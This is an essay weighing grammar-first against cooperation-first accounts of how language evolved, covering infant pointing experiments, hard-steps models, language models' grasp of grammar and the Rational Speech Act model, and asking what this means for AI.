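# Shared intentionality and theory of mind as the hard part behind language

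## The claim that social abilities, not grammar, made language rare

Humans are the only living species with full language, meaning an open-ended stock of words, with rules for combining them into new sentences without limit. Linguists, psychologists and biologists disagree about which change in the human lineage made it possible. Some think the decisive change was grammar, the ability to nest units inside larger units. Others think it was social, and that people first came to share goals and attention, to want to inform one another, and to work out what others knew and intended, with grammar building on those abilities later.

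Language models have made the disagreement practical. They are neural networks that developers train to predict text (pretraining) and usually train further to follow instructions and complete tasks (post-training). They write fluent, grammatical prose, so if grammar was the rare part of language, they already have it. It is much less clear whether they have the social abilities that the other side considers the rare part.

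### Pointing, joint attention and theory of mind

Two people are standing at a bus stop, and one of them points up the road. If both are waiting for the bus, the gesture means that the bus is coming. But if both know that a thief took the pointer's bicycle last week, and a bicycle just like it is leaning against a tree up the road, the same gesture means "that is my stolen bike". Neither message uses grammar, and they differ only because of what the two people know about each other.

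*A New Look at Infant Pointing* (Tomasello, Carpenter and Liszkowski, 2007) also uses a bicycle to make this point, and adds that each person must know that the other knows the relevant fact. Suppose you have been thinking about buying a certain kind of tyre but have told nobody, and a companion points at a bicycle that has those tyres. You will probably conclude that your companion means something else, because your companion cannot know you were thinking about them. Psychologists use the term common ground for what partners know in this way and can therefore leave unsaid. Joint attention is the perceptual version, in which two individuals attend to the same thing while both know that they are doing so together.

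Interpreting the gesture also takes some theory of mind, or mind-reading, which is the ability to attribute knowledge, beliefs, desires and intentions to others. The standard test is the false-belief task, which checks whether someone predicts that a person will act on a belief that is no longer true. In the best-known version, an experimenter acts out a story with two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne takes the marble and hides it in a box. The experimenter then asks the child where Sally will look for her marble when she comes back. The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see Anne move the marble. A child who keeps track only of the marble will say the box.

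Theory of mind can occur without joint attention. The child who predicts Sally's search doesn't share attention with her, whereas the two people at the bus stop must share attention with each other. Michael Tomasello, the psychologist behind much of this work, once put more weight on understanding intentions. But evidence grew that some apes understand a fair amount about what others see and intend. In *Understanding and sharing intentions*, Tomasello, Carpenter and colleagues (2005) concluded that such understanding "cannot be the whole story" of what sets human cognition apart.

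### What makes an evolutionary step hard

A hard step is an evolutionary change so improbable that most lineages, or most habitable planets, would never make it in the time available. The physicist Brandon Carter introduced the idea in 1983, and *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) sets out his reasoning. The Earth is roughly 5 billion years old, and Carter took the Sun's stable lifetime to be about 10 billion. If planets typically needed far less time than that to produce intelligent observers, we should expect to find ourselves on a much younger Earth. Carter inferred that the typical time is far longer than the time available, so most planets never produce intelligent observers and the few that do tend to produce them late.

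Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, estimates how many hard steps led to humans, counting the combination of traits that separates humans from their close animal relatives as one step. Suppose a planet stays habitable for a time *T* and has to pass *n* hard steps in order. Among the planets that pass all of them, step number *m* comes on average at *mT*/(*n* + 1), so the final step comes *n*/(*n* + 1) of the way through the habitable period. If humans appeared about 80% of the way through the Earth's habitable period, the best fit is four steps. Allowing 1.5 billion years for slow changes in the atmosphere and climate lowers Watson's estimate to between two and three.

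Language is only one of many items in that combination. All eight sets of candidate steps that Mills and colleagues tabulate include the origin of *Homo sapiens*, a heading that covers phrases as different as "human intelligence" and "civilization". Language is named in another list, the "major transitions in evolution" that the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry proposed in 1995. So "language was a hard step" is a narrower claim than the one Carter's model supports. Mills and colleagues doubt even the broader claim. A trait can look unique because every other lineage that had it died out, or because the first lineage to acquire it took over the niche and kept others from evolving it.

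### Grammar first or cooperation first

The best-known defenders of the syntax-first account are the linguist Noam Chomsky and the computer scientist Robert Berwick. They laid it out in full with Bolhuis and Tattersall in the essay *How Could Language Have Evolved?* (2014). The essay reduces the core of syntax to one operation, Merge, which takes two units *a* and *b* and forms the set {*a*, *b*}. From *the* and *apples* it forms {the, apples}. Merge can also apply to its own output any number of times, so adding *ate* gives {ate, {the, apples}}. The same operation accounts for the otherwise odd fact that words in human languages often appear far from where we interpret them. In "Guess what boys eat", *what* names the thing eaten but stands in front of *boys*. Merge can combine {boys, {eat, what}} with the *what* it already contains to give {what, {boys, {eat, what}}}, and speakers then pronounce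 only the first copy.

On this account, communication is "largely irrelevant" to how the language faculty arose. Merge built structured thoughts, and speech or sign is a way to express them. Bolhuis and his co-authors point out that no other species shows this kind of syntax, including chimpanzees taught to sign. They also argue that the change was recent and quick. Any normal child can learn any human language, which suggests that the faculty has changed little since it appeared. The earliest undisputed symbolic objects (pierced shell beads about 100,000 years old and engraved plaques about 80,000 years old) date from long after the first anatomically modern humans, who lived about 200,000 years ago. They grant that this evidence is indirect and that their thesis is "far from being established". Proponents usually place the origin of Merge between 200,000 and 60,000 years ago, according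 to *A bounded hierarchy framework for the evolution of syntax*.

Even people who accept Merge disagree about how sudden the change was. In *Language evolution and complexity considerations*, Martins and Boeckx (2019) object that an operation can be simple to write down and still take many evolutionary steps to build. In *All or nothing*, Berwick and Chomsky (2019) accept this as a general point and agree that many steps came before Merge, but they maintain that Merge itself arrived in one. I think this exchange pays too little attention to why only one lineage made the change, if it was as minor as Bolhuis and colleagues suggest. Part of the answer may be that Merge was not the only thing missing. Bolhuis and colleagues list word-like concepts and some way to externalise the results among the things language still needed, and they say little about where the concepts came from.

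In *Communicating Without Conventions*, Tomasello (2021) argues that people cannot turn a way of communicating into a convention unless they can already communicate without one. Infants appear to have this ability. When one mother was looking for a missing refrigerator magnet, her child of thirteen and a half months pointed to the basket of fruit that hid it. Deaf children of hearing parents encounter almost no conventional language in their first year, yet they start pointing at about the usual age. Great apes do not point things out for one another. Tomasello's explanation is shared intentionality, the skills and motives that let people form joint goals, attend to things together and act as a "we".

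*Expression unleashed* (2022) also favours a social account, but it starts from informative intentions (intentions to make someone believe or notice something) rather than shared goals. It treats language as one of many ways to express and recognise these intentions. Some researchers credit chimpanzees and orangutans with joint attention and joint commitments, according to the entry on shared intentionality in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS). If they are right, these abilities are less rare than social accounts based on them require.

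### The argument about AI

Together, the social account and the idea of a hard step suggest an argument about AI:

1. Language was a rare step in evolution.
2. The rare part was social.
3. Text does not supply that part.
4. Therefore AI still faces a hard step.

The discussion below assumes premise 1, which Mills and colleagues doubt, and tests premises 2 and 3 and the inference to 4. The inference needs its own test because evolution and engineering search in different ways. A change that mutation and selection almost never produced might be easy for people to make, because they can aim at it and can train a system on the output of minds that already have it.

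Premise 3 has some initial plausibility, but it could be false. Tomasello observes that the more two people share, the less they need to express. For example, a dentist can hold out a hand and receive the right instrument without naming it. Writers also leave out much of what they expect readers to know, so text may contain the least about what people share most. But novels, letters and transcripts are full of people explaining what others believe and want, and picking up on this would help a system predict the next line of a conversation.

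The choice between the two accounts matters for premise 2. If Merge was the rare part, the relevant question is whether models have acquired nested structure, and there is now a good deal of evidence on that.

### What models have learned about grammar from text

For decades, many linguists thought no learner could get grammar from the statistics of text. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, trace this view to Chomsky's 1957 example "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", a nonsensical but grammatical sentence that becomes ungrammatical when its words are reversed. Chomsky reasoned that neither version had ever occurred in English, so a statistical model would have to rule out both for the same reason.

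A model's raw probabilities are not enough to show whether it has learned grammar, because they also depend on how common the words are. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵, so the grammatical sentence is about 64 times less likely. Researchers therefore compare sentences that differ in a single word. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model that has learned agreement should give *are* a higher probability than *is*, even though the nearest noun is singular. In one such test, GPT-2 gave the correct verb the higher probability every time when the subject was plural and 79% of the time when it was singular. People produce the right form in such sentences about 85% of the time.

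Models might still pass by memorising patterns. To check this, Kabir Ahuja and colleagues trained models on English-like text in which subjects and verbs always stood next to each other. Two rules fit such text equally well: the verb agrees with its subject, or it agrees with whatever noun comes just before it. When the researchers tested sentences in which other words separated the subject and verb, the models made the verb agree with the subject, as people do. The training text contained no such sentences, so this result is hard to explain without some representation of structure.

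*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published Futrell and Mahowald's article alongside responses from other researchers, several of them hostile. Bolhuis and co-authors called language models "useless for linguistics", arguing that they are probabilistic, need vast amounts of data and work on strings of words, while the human mind generates hierarchical structures. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, reply that the conclusion does not follow. Children learn language from sound, and nobody infers that they can represent only sound. Probabilistic grammars with hierarchical structure have long existed. Experiments that alter a model's internal states and observe the effect on its output also suggest that the model contains hierarchical structure.

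Another objection concerns "impossible languages", which are artificial languages with rules that no human language has, such as ones that depend purely on word order. If models learned these as readily as English, their success with English would reveal little about human language. Julie Kallini and colleagues, including Futrell and Mahowald, found that every impossible variant they tried was harder for models to learn than English. The test may not separate models from people very well anyway, because human subjects in a 2003 experiment learned an impossible variant of Italian about as quickly and accurately as real Italian.

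Most of these objections concern whether models explain the human mind. The argument about AI depends only on the weaker claim that training on text can produce a system with a working command of grammar, and this has happened. Models did not have to repeat whatever evolution did, because the text came from people who already had grammar. Futrell and Mahowald acknowledge that models are trained on far more words than any child hears, that most of the tests are in English, and that a model's analysis of a sentence can be wrong. These limits do not show that models cannot learn grammar. Futrell and Mahowald also distinguish linguistic form from linguistic function, and note that a model may master the form of a sentence without grasping what follows from it. Agreement tests measure form, so a perfect score would not show whether a model could work out why somebody was pointing at a bicycle.

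## How shared goals and joint attention could lead to language

Tomasello proposes that people did things together before they could speak. Shared intentionality first let them communicate by pointing, he argues, and acted-out gestures, words and grammar came later. Most of the evidence comes from infants around their first birthday, who begin to point before they can talk.

### What a joint goal consists of

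In an example from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, two people are walking side by side along a road. An onlooker might not be able to tell whether they are friends out for a walk or strangers who happen to be going the same way. If one of them turns off without a word, the other would carry on if they were strangers, but would be surprised and probably protest if they were friends out for a walk.

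On Tomasello's account, the friends have a joint goal. Each wants the two of them to walk together, and it is common ground between them that they both want this. Wanting the same outcome is not enough, since two strangers may both want to reach the station without wanting to go together. Privately hoping for company is not enough either, because two hikers who each hope to climb a hill together have no reason to wait at the bottom if neither knows what the other wants.

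Suppose two people are carrying a table through a doorway, one walking forwards and the other backwards. Because they share the goal of getting it through, each has to keep track of the other's role as well as their own. They attend jointly to whatever matters for the goal, but each sees it from a different end. The person walking forwards can see a step behind the other's heels, and so has something worth communicating and a reason to communicate it, because if the partner trips, they both fail. Their agreement to move the table ("Can you take that end?" "Sure") also creates a joint commitment, so either can fairly complain if the other puts it down and wanders off.

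Tomasello took much of this from philosophers. Michael Bratman analysed shared cooperative activities, such as painting a house together, in terms of the participants' intentions and plans. John Searle described collective intentionality, which allows a group to treat a piece of paper as money. Gilbert contributed the idea of joint commitment, which gives partners the right to rebuke each other. Tomasello and co-workers then asked when these abilities appear in children, and whether any other species has them.

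Children seem to form joint goals in their second year. *Shared intentionality* (Tomasello and Carpenter, 2007) describes an experiment in which an adult played collaborative games with children aged 18 and 24 months, then stopped partway through. Children of both ages tried to get the adult to start again. When a task ended with the child getting a toy out of an apparatus, the child often put the toy back to do the task again. A child who only wanted the toy would have no reason to do this, although a child who enjoyed working the apparatus might. The evidence is weaker for younger infants. In *Helping and Cooperation at 14 Months of Age*, Warneken and Tomasello (2007) found that 14-month-olds sometimes tried to re-engage a partner who had stopped, and concluded only that this might show some grasp of a shared goal.

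### Requesting, informing and sharing

Tomasello and colleagues distinguish three cooperative motives for communicating. People request help, inform others of things they would find useful, and share feelings about something in the hope that others will feel the same way. The same gesture can serve any of these motives. Someone who points at a glass may want you to fill it, to notice that it is about to fall, or to admire it.

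Tomasello and colleagues argue that requests can also be cooperative, although requesting might seem the least social of these motives because an infant could treat an adult simply as a tool for getting things. They cite an experiment in which an adult misunderstood children's requests but happened to give them the right thing. The children still corrected the misunderstanding, which suggests that they cared whether the adult knew what they wanted. But these children were 30 months old, and infants start pointing at 11 or 12 months, so the experiment is weak evidence about the earliest requests.

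There has been more dispute about sharing. The psychologist Chris Moore and colleagues argued that 12-month-olds point to get a warm reaction to themselves, and have no particular interest in directing anyone's attention to an object. In *Twelve-month-olds point to share attention and interest*, Liszkowski, Carpenter and colleagues (2004) tested this with 75 infants. Puppets and lights appeared in openings in a screen, and an adult ignored them until the infant pointed. The adult then reacted for ten seconds in one of four ways, and each infant saw only one kind of reaction throughout the session:

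- looking back and forth between the object and the infant while talking excitedly about the object
- talking excitedly to the infant and ignoring the object
- looking at the object in silence
- ignoring both

Infants pointed on the most trials when the adult shared their interest in the object. They also repeated the gesture less often within a trial, which Liszkowski and colleagues took as a sign that the infants had got what they wanted. If infants only wanted attention for themselves, excited talk about them should have worked just as well. Infants held each point for almost a second longer when the adult shared their interest than when the adult attended only to them, but this difference was not statistically significant.

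In *Infant Pointing*, Victoria Southgate, van Maanen and Csibra accept that infants point to communicate, but propose that they are asking for information. The 2004 experiment can't rule this out, because the adult who shared the infants' interest also talked about the object, while the adult who looked at it in silence told them nothing. Liszkowski and colleagues allowed that infants might be trying to learn something from the adult's comment.

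Pointing is harder to explain as a question when the infant already knows what the adult needs to find out. In *12- and 18-Month-Olds Point to Provide Information for Others* (2006), Liszkowski, Carpenter and colleagues had 53 infants watch an adult drop an object, apparently by accident, and then look around for it. At 12 months, 88% of the infants pointed to the object at least once, and at 18 months 93% did. Because the fall itself might have caught their interest, the researchers ran a second experiment with 32 other infants and two objects. The adult used one object, such as a hole-puncher, and left the other alone. In most trials someone then moved both objects, and the adult began searching for the one used earlier.

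The 12-month-olds pointed to the object the adult needed on 24% of trials and to the other object on 9%. For the 18-month-olds, the figures were 35% and 10%. About 80% of the points came before the adult asked where anything was. The infants did not whine for the objects and seldom reached for them, so they probably weren't pointing to request them.

These infants might still have preferred the needed object because they had just seen the adult use it. A later experiment addressed this by using objects that differed only in whether the adult had seen where they went. *Twelve-month-olds communicate helpfully and appropriately for knowledgeable and ignorant partners* (Liszkowski, Carpenter and Tomasello, 2008) reports that infants pointed more often to the object whose location the adult did not know.

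In *Pointing Behavior in Infants Reflects the Communication Partner's Attentional and Knowledge States* (2014), infants' pointing also depended on what their partner had noticed and knew. The infants had about equal experience with both objects, so an infant pointing to ask for information would have had no obvious reason to favour either one. The experiment could not rule out that the infants were pointing to share their interest with the experimenter.

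I think these experiments make a good case that some 12-month-olds sometimes point to inform, but they don't establish that informing is the usual reason for pointing at that age. In the two-object experiment of 2006, the 12-month-olds did not point on about two-thirds of trials, even though the researchers had recruited only infants whose parents said they already pointed. If Southgate and colleagues are right about most early pointing, infants still rely on joint attention and expect adults to help them, but the wish to help others by informing them plays a smaller part in the origin of pointing than Tomasello supposes.

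### Using shared experience to work out what someone means

A listener also has to use common ground to work out what a speaker is referring to. In *Understanding Attention*, Tomasello and Haberl (2003) had infants play with two toys and two adults. One adult then left the room while the infant and the other adult played with a third toy. When the first adult came back, all three toys were on a tray. The adult looked towards them, said "Wow!" and asked the infant to hand "it" over. The infant was familiar with all three toys by then, but only the third was new to the adult, so the adult probably meant that one.

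The 18-month-olds chose this toy reliably. The 12-month-olds also tended to choose it, but they chose it nearly as often when the adult had stayed in the room and watched, so they may have been picking the most recent toy. Tomasello and Haberl therefore ran a second study with 48 more 12-month-olds, in which the adult missed the first toy instead of the last. This time the infants chose the missed toy more often than the control group did, though the difference was barely significant on a one-tailed test.

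Infants might succeed on this task just by keeping track of what another person has seen. Moll and Tomasello (2007) tested whether it mattered how the adult had come to know the familiar toys. The 14-month-olds identified which toy was new to the adult only if they and the adult had played with the other toys together. The 18-month-olds also succeeded when they had only watched the adult handle those toys. This fits Tomasello's view that infants first learn what others know by sharing experiences with them, and only later by observing them.

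In these studies the adult wanted something new, but people also get excited about things they remember enjoying together. *Fourteen-Month-Olds Know What "We" Have Shared in a Special Way* (Moll, Richter and colleagues, 2008) tested whether infants understand this kind of excitement, using 108 infants. An adult and an infant came across the same unusual toy in three places (on a corridor floor, under a cloth and in a box), and the adult was delighted each time. They then played with two other toys in a more ordinary way. Later, the adult saw all three toys on a tray, got excited and asked for "it" without looking at or reaching for any of them.

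Infants chose the special toy more often than chance when the adult making the request had enjoyed it together with them. When a different adult made the request, they chose at random, so they weren't just picking the toy they found most exciting. They also chose at random when the adult making the request had discovered the toy alone while the infants watched, so they weren't just picking the toy the adult found most exciting. Each infant made only one choice, so the result holds for the groups and may not describe what any single infant can do reliably.

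Shared activity also affects what infants think a gesture is for. Tomasello and colleagues describe an experiment in which an adult pointed at a toy while playing with 18-month-olds. The infants put the toy in a basket if they had been tidying up with the adult, but added it to the stack if they had been stacking rings on a post together. When a second adult who had not been tidying up with them came in and pointed at the same toy, the infants did not put it away.

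Infants also use shared experience when they are the ones pointing. In *Infants' Use of Shared Experience in Declarative Pointing*, Liebal, Carpenter and Tomasello found that 18-month-olds preferred to point out a picture of something they had enjoyed with a particular adult, but only when they were with that adult. The results for 14-month-olds were mixed.

It is less clear that the infants know that both of them know. *Analysis of the cognitive processes involved in creating and sustaining cooperative group activity* reviews several of these experiments and considers it improbable that such understanding amounts to common knowledge, which on the strict philosophical definition requires that I know that you know that I know, and so on without end. Common ground, as Tomasello and colleagues use the term, does not require this endless chain. But the experiments do not demonstrate common ground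 either, because an infant could pass by remembering what happened with whom.

### From pointing to grammar

Pointing has no fixed meaning, unlike a Morse signal, which the sender and receiver match to a letter using a shared table. Tomasello and colleagues report an experiment in which an adult hid a toy in one of two buckets and then pointed to the right one. Infants of 14 months found the toy. In another condition, the adult's hand had the same shape and was directed at the same bucket, but the adult was absorbed in examining their own wrist, and infants did not use the hand as a clue. Infants treated the hand shape as a message only when they took it as meant for them and as part of the game.

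Babies extend their index fingers at three months, when they already want things from adults and enjoy exchanging emotions with them, but they don't point to communicate until about 12 months. Tomasello's explanation is that pointing requires both sharing emotions, which babies do from soon after birth, and understanding what other people are trying to do and what they are paying attention to, which develops between about nine and 12 months. He calls the combination joint intentionality, the ability to share goals and attention with a particular partner, and dates its beginnings to about nine months.

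Pantomime is the next stage in the proposed evolutionary order. Pointing can refer to absent things only in a limited way, as when infants point to the place where an interesting object used to be. Someone who mimes digging can bring to mind an activity that is not happening and a tool that is not there. But the audience has to realise that the person is not really digging and is making the movements for their benefit. They also have to work out whether the mime is a request for a spade, a suggestion to go and look for roots or an account of what happened yesterday. The resemblance to digging narrows down the possibilities, but the audience needs common ground to choose between those that remain.

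Conventions can develop as people reuse a mime. Those who know what it means can shorten it, and newcomers can copy the short version because it works, without knowing what it once resembled. The sign may eventually become arbitrary, but it still works because everyone in the group expects everyone else to know it, including people they have never met. This requires what Tomasello calls collective intentionality, the ability to take part in a group with shared conventions, norms and institutions. On his account, children develop this ability at about age three.

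In one study that Tomasello and Carpenter describe, an adult showed two- and three-year-olds an action called "daxing", and a puppet then did it wrong. Almost all the children protested to some degree, and many told the puppet what it should do. They treated daxing as having a correct form that applied to a newcomer too. Children learn words well before they are three, so they presumably first use them with familiar partners and only later understand that the whole group is expected to use them the same way.

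Even when a word has an established meaning, a child still has to work out what it is. A child who hears a new word as a rabbit runs past cannot tell from the sound whether it means the rabbit, its colour or its running. Tomasello and colleagues cite evidence that mothers' talk during joint attention is related to their children's early language, while mothers' talk at other times is not. This is only a correlation, but we would expect it if children use joint attention to work out what words mean.

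Pointing may also have helped grammar develop. When two people are already attending to something, pointing can add new information about it, much as a predicate does for the topic of a sentence. Many of children's earliest combinations pair a gesture with a word. For example, a child might point at an empty chair and say "Daddy". The chair is the topic, and the child uses the word to say whose it is.

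Tomasello links the further growth of grammar to the three motives. Requests about things in view need little structure. Informing people about absent things requires ways to mark who did what to whom, and when. Telling stories requires ways to keep track of people through a series of events.

Tomasello's account gives a reason why grammar would have been useful, but it doesn't explain how people became able to nest units inside one another without limit, which is the ability Berwick and Chomsky consider decisive. Studying infants can't settle the order in which gesture and language evolved either, because infants grow up among people who already have a language and usually say their first words only a couple of months after they begin to point. Their development is good evidence that communication can begin without a conventional code, but little evidence that our ancestors went through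 a long stage of pantomime.

### The dispute over "we-intentionality"

In *Expression unleashed*, Christophe Heintz and Thom Scott-Phillips argue that "we-intentionality", another name for shared intentionality, is a behavioural phenomenon that needs explaining, not a cognitive process. When two friends walk together, we can describe them as acting as a "we", but each has a separate brain. An explanation has to identify what happens in each brain that makes the friends wait for each other and protest when one leaves.

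Tomasello's definition of a joint goal partly breaks it down into what each partner wants and knows. But the more completely this can be done, the less the "we" adds to the explanation. Ordinary goals, some theory of mind and a wish to cooperate might be enough to explain joint goals.

The idea that infants first come to understand others' intentions through joint action may be circular. Bratman's account of shared intention requires each partner to understand a good deal about the other's intentions. If infants need that understanding before they can act jointly, joint action can't be what first gives it to them. One way to avoid this is to define a simpler kind of joint action, in which partners share a goal but don't need to represent each other's intentions in such detail.

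Tomasello and colleagues acknowledge that infants begin to understand other people's intentions and to share intentions at about the same age. Infant development alone therefore cannot show which ability makes pointing possible, so the argument that sharing intentions is a distinct ability has to rest largely on comparisons with apes.

In books published in 2022 and 2024, Tomasello restated the theory in terms of agency. An individual agent has a goal, acts on it, monitors the results and adjusts its behavior when necessary. Two people form a joint agency when they set a goal that both know they share, attend jointly to their progress and coordinate their roles. A cultural group can form a collective agency, in which conventions and norms coordinate people who may not know one another.

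This makes the theory more precise about what acting as a "we" involves and connects human cooperation to the way other animals control their own actions. I don't think it fully answers Heintz and Scott-Phillips, because individual minds still have to do the monitoring and coordinating. Whether sharing intentions is a distinct human ability affects premise 2 of the argument about AI, that the rare part of language was social. If it is, it could be the rare part. If it combines abilities that other species also have, the rare part would have to be the combination, or the motive to use those abilities to help others.

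## How speakers and listeners use each other's intentions

Heintz and Scott-Phillips explain communication by asking how one person works out what another is trying to get across, without appealing to a "we". The approach goes back to "Meaning", a 1957 article by the philosopher Paul Grice. Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson later turned Grice's ideas into relevance theory, a psychological account of how listeners interpret speakers. Heintz and Scott-Phillips use this theory to explain how language could have evolved.

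### Codes and evidence

Sperber (1995), in *How do we communicate?*, wrote that the obvious explanation of communication, a shared code, would be a great one but isn't true. In that explanation, the speaker turns a thought into words, and a listener who knows the same code turns the words back into the thought.

Scott-Phillips set out an alternative to the code model of communication in the book *Speaking Our Minds* and summarised it for the International Cognition and Culture Institute's *'Speaking Our Minds' Book Club* (2015). A code consists of two associations, one between a state of the world and a signal, and one between the signal and a response. Bee dances fit this description well, because the position of the flowers determines the dance and the dance determines where the other bees fly. But someone who says "It's raining" may mean that you should take an umbrella or that your parents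 won't be visiting after all, and the English code gives the same result in both cases. People can also communicate without a code. If Amy picks up her empty glass in a bar and waves it gently at Barry, he will probably understand that she wants to stay for another drink, even if nobody has ever waved a glass at him before.

A communicator gives her audience evidence of what she intends, and the audience infers the rest. Scott-Phillips calls this ostensive communication, because she openly shows that she intends to inform them. Words make the evidence much more precise. You can ask someone to help with dinner by pushing the unchopped vegetables towards them, but it is hard to ask for help with next Sunday's dinner without words. On this view, a language is a code that people added to a kind of communication they already had.

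Recognising intentions also makes the first signals easier to explain. A coded signal and the response to it are each useless without the other, so one of them has to evolve for some other reason first. People who can recognise each other's intentions don't have this problem, because they can make up a signal when they need one.

The central idea comes from Grice's article, which distinguished the way dark clouds mean rain from the way a person means something. If the clouds do mean rain, it will rain, but a person can say "It's going to rain" and be wrong. According to Grice, people mean something by an action when they intend it to affect an audience "by means of the recognition of this intention".

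### Mary, Peter and the berries

Suppose Mary and Peter come across an unfamiliar bush, and Mary knows that its berries are edible. If she eats some because she is hungry, Peter could learn that they are edible, even though she isn't trying to tell him anything.

She might also eat them in front of him so that he will find out, in which case she has an informative intention. She doesn't need Peter to realise this, since he can learn just as much if he thinks she is eating because she is hungry.

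Or she might catch Peter's eye and eat the berries slowly, with exaggerated pleasure. In this case she also has a communicative intention, which is the intention that Peter recognise her informative intention. Each step in the following list adds one mental state to the one before:

1. Peter believes that the berries are edible.
2. Mary intends that Peter believe that the berries are edible. (This is her informative intention.)
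3. Peter believes that Mary intends that he believe that the berries are edible.
4. Mary intends that Peter believe that she intends that he believe that the berries are edible. (This is her communicative intention.)

The last sentence contains four nested mental states. Mary has the outermost intention but doesn't have to think about having it, so she needs to represent only three. Peter has to represent all four to fully grasp her communicative intention.

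People often try to inform others while hiding their intention to do so. In *Expression unleashed*, Heintz and Scott-Phillips describe a dinner guest who would like more wine but thinks it rude to ask. The guest waits until the hosts are looking elsewhere and moves the empty glass to where they will notice it. The paper also describes Claire, who leaves Dwight's keys on the table so that he won't forget them. If Dwight works out for himself why the keys are there, he may conclude that she thinks he is absent-minded and didn't want to embarrass him by mentioning it.

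Making her intention open means Mary no longer needs direct evidence. She can mime eating the berries without touching them, and Peter will still understand. If the berries were poisonous, she could show this directly only by eating some and falling ill, but she could safely mime it. Heintz and Scott-Phillips think this is what makes human communication open-ended. Peter always has the same narrow task of working out what Mary wants him to believe, but that belief could be about anything.

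Peter can also understand Mary without believing her. Heintz and Scott-Phillips use the term epistemic vigilance for the listener's ability to decide whether to believe a message they have understood. They think this kind of communication stays honest enough to be worth attending to because people can choose their partners and benefit from a good reputation.

Once Peter knows that Mary is trying to tell him something, he still has to work out what. Her mime could mean that she is hungry, or that he eats too much. According to relevance theory, openly demanding someone's attention leads them to expect something worth attending to. They then look for an interpretation that is worth the effort of working it out, given what the communicator wants and is able to do. Without this expectation, Amy waving her glass would be puzzling. The process is also involuntary, so people who don't want to know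 how a film ends can't help understanding a spoiler.

### The Rational Speech Act model

It is hard to use principles like these to predict how strongly a listener will favour one interpretation over another. Goodman and Frank's *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* describes the Rational Speech Act (RSA) model, which can be used to calculate this. In the model, the speaker chooses words for their effect on a listener, and the listener reasons backwards from that choice to what the speaker meant.

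In one example, one of three faces belongs to the speaker's friend: a plain one, one with glasses only, or one with a hat and glasses. The speaker can describe the friend using only "glasses" or "hat", and says, "My friend has glasses." Two of the faces fit this description, but most people choose the one with glasses only. If the friend had been the one in the hat, the speaker would probably have mentioned the hat.

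The model has three parts. In the formulas, *w* is a possible state of the world (here, which face is the friend), *u* is what the speaker says, *P*(*w*) is how likely the listener thought *w* was before hearing *u*, and ∝ means "is proportional to".

- A literal listener rules out everything that would make the words false and changes nothing else: *L*₀(*w* | *u*) ∝ *P*(*w*) if *u* is true of *w*, and 0 otherwise.
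- A speaker prefers words that would lead this literal listener to the right answer: *S*(*u* | *w*) ∝ exp(*α* log *L*₀(*w* | *u*)), which is the same as *L*₀(*w* | *u*) raised to the power *α*.
- A pragmatic listener works out which state of the world would have led such a speaker to choose those words: *L*₁(*w* | *u*) ∝ *S*(*u* | *w*) *P*(*w*).

The rationality parameter *α* controls how strongly the speaker prefers the more informative word. Suppose *α* is 1 and each face is equally likely to be the friend. A literal listener who hears "glasses" assigns a probability of 1/2 to each of the two faces with glasses. If the word is "hat", the listener is certain that the friend is the one with the hat.

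A speaker whose friend has only glasses has to say "glasses". If the friend has both glasses and a hat, "glasses" gives the literal listener a 1/2 chance of picking the right face, and "hat" gives a chance of 1. The speaker chooses between the words in that ratio, saying "glasses" 1/3 of the time and "hat" 2/3 of the time. The pragmatic listener who hears "glasses" therefore compares how likely the speaker was to say it for each face, which is 1 for the glasses-only face and 1/3 for the face with both. Scaled to add up to 1, these become 3/4 and 1/4.

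| | Plain | Glasses only | Hat and glasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal listener hears "glasses" | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Literal listener hears "hat" | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Speaker says "glasses" | no true word | 1 | 1/3 |
| Speaker says "hat" | no true word | 0 | 2/3 |
| Pragmatic listener hears "glasses" | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Pragmatic listener hears "hat" | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The word "glasses" means the same throughout. The probability rises from 1/2 to 3/4 only because the listener assumes the speaker was trying to be helpful. If *α* is 2, the speaker prefers informative words more strongly, and the probability rises to 5/6.

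The listener's prior beliefs also affect the interpretation. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) recommends comparing the pragmatic interpretation with the literal one to separate the effect of these beliefs from that of reasoning about the speaker. Suppose both people know that the friend is three times as likely to be the person with the hat and glasses as the person with glasses only. On a literal interpretation, "glasses" then gives the glasses-only face a probability of 1/4. With *α* at 1, the pragmatic listener raises this to 7/16 because the speaker didn't mention a hat, though the face with the hat is still more likely.

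People behave much like this in simple games. In one set of experiments that Goodman and Frank describe, participants looked at geometric shapes and divided $100 between the possible answers. Some bet on which word a speaker would use, and others on which shape a speaker meant. The model's predictions correlated strongly with the average bets in both cases. Three-year-olds also show signs of drawing the right conclusion in games like the one with the faces. But older children do surprisingly badly on some other inferences. In one experiment, most five-year-olds accepted the statement "some of the horses jumped over the fence" when all of them had, possibly because they didn't consider that the speaker could have said "all" instead.

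The model fits listeners better than it fits speakers. Real speakers often say more than they need to, such as "glasses and no hat", perhaps because they aren't sure the listener will draw the inference. Most people also seem to stop after a few steps of reasoning about each other. A speaker could anticipate how a pragmatic listener will reason, and the listener could anticipate that the speaker has done so, but participants generally performed at chance when a game required this deeper reasoning. In a more complex experiment, about 15% of participants showed some evidence of it.

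The RSA model leaves out Peter's first step, which is to notice that Mary's eating is a message at all. Its listener already knows that the speaker is trying to communicate and which words were available, so the calculation covers only the step from the evidence to the informative intention. That step needs just two levels, a listener who thinks about a speaker who thinks about what a listener will believe. To explain how Peter notices the message, relevance theorists need the communicative intention, which has four levels.

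### Whether infants could manage four levels

If ostensive communication made language possible, people must have been capable of it before they had language, and infants must be capable of it before they can talk. Sperber, in *Metarepresentations in an Evolutionary Perspective*, thinks that representing nested mental states comes as naturally to humans as echolocation does to bats. He points out that adults easily understand the sentence "Peter thinks that Mary said that it is implausible that pigs fly".

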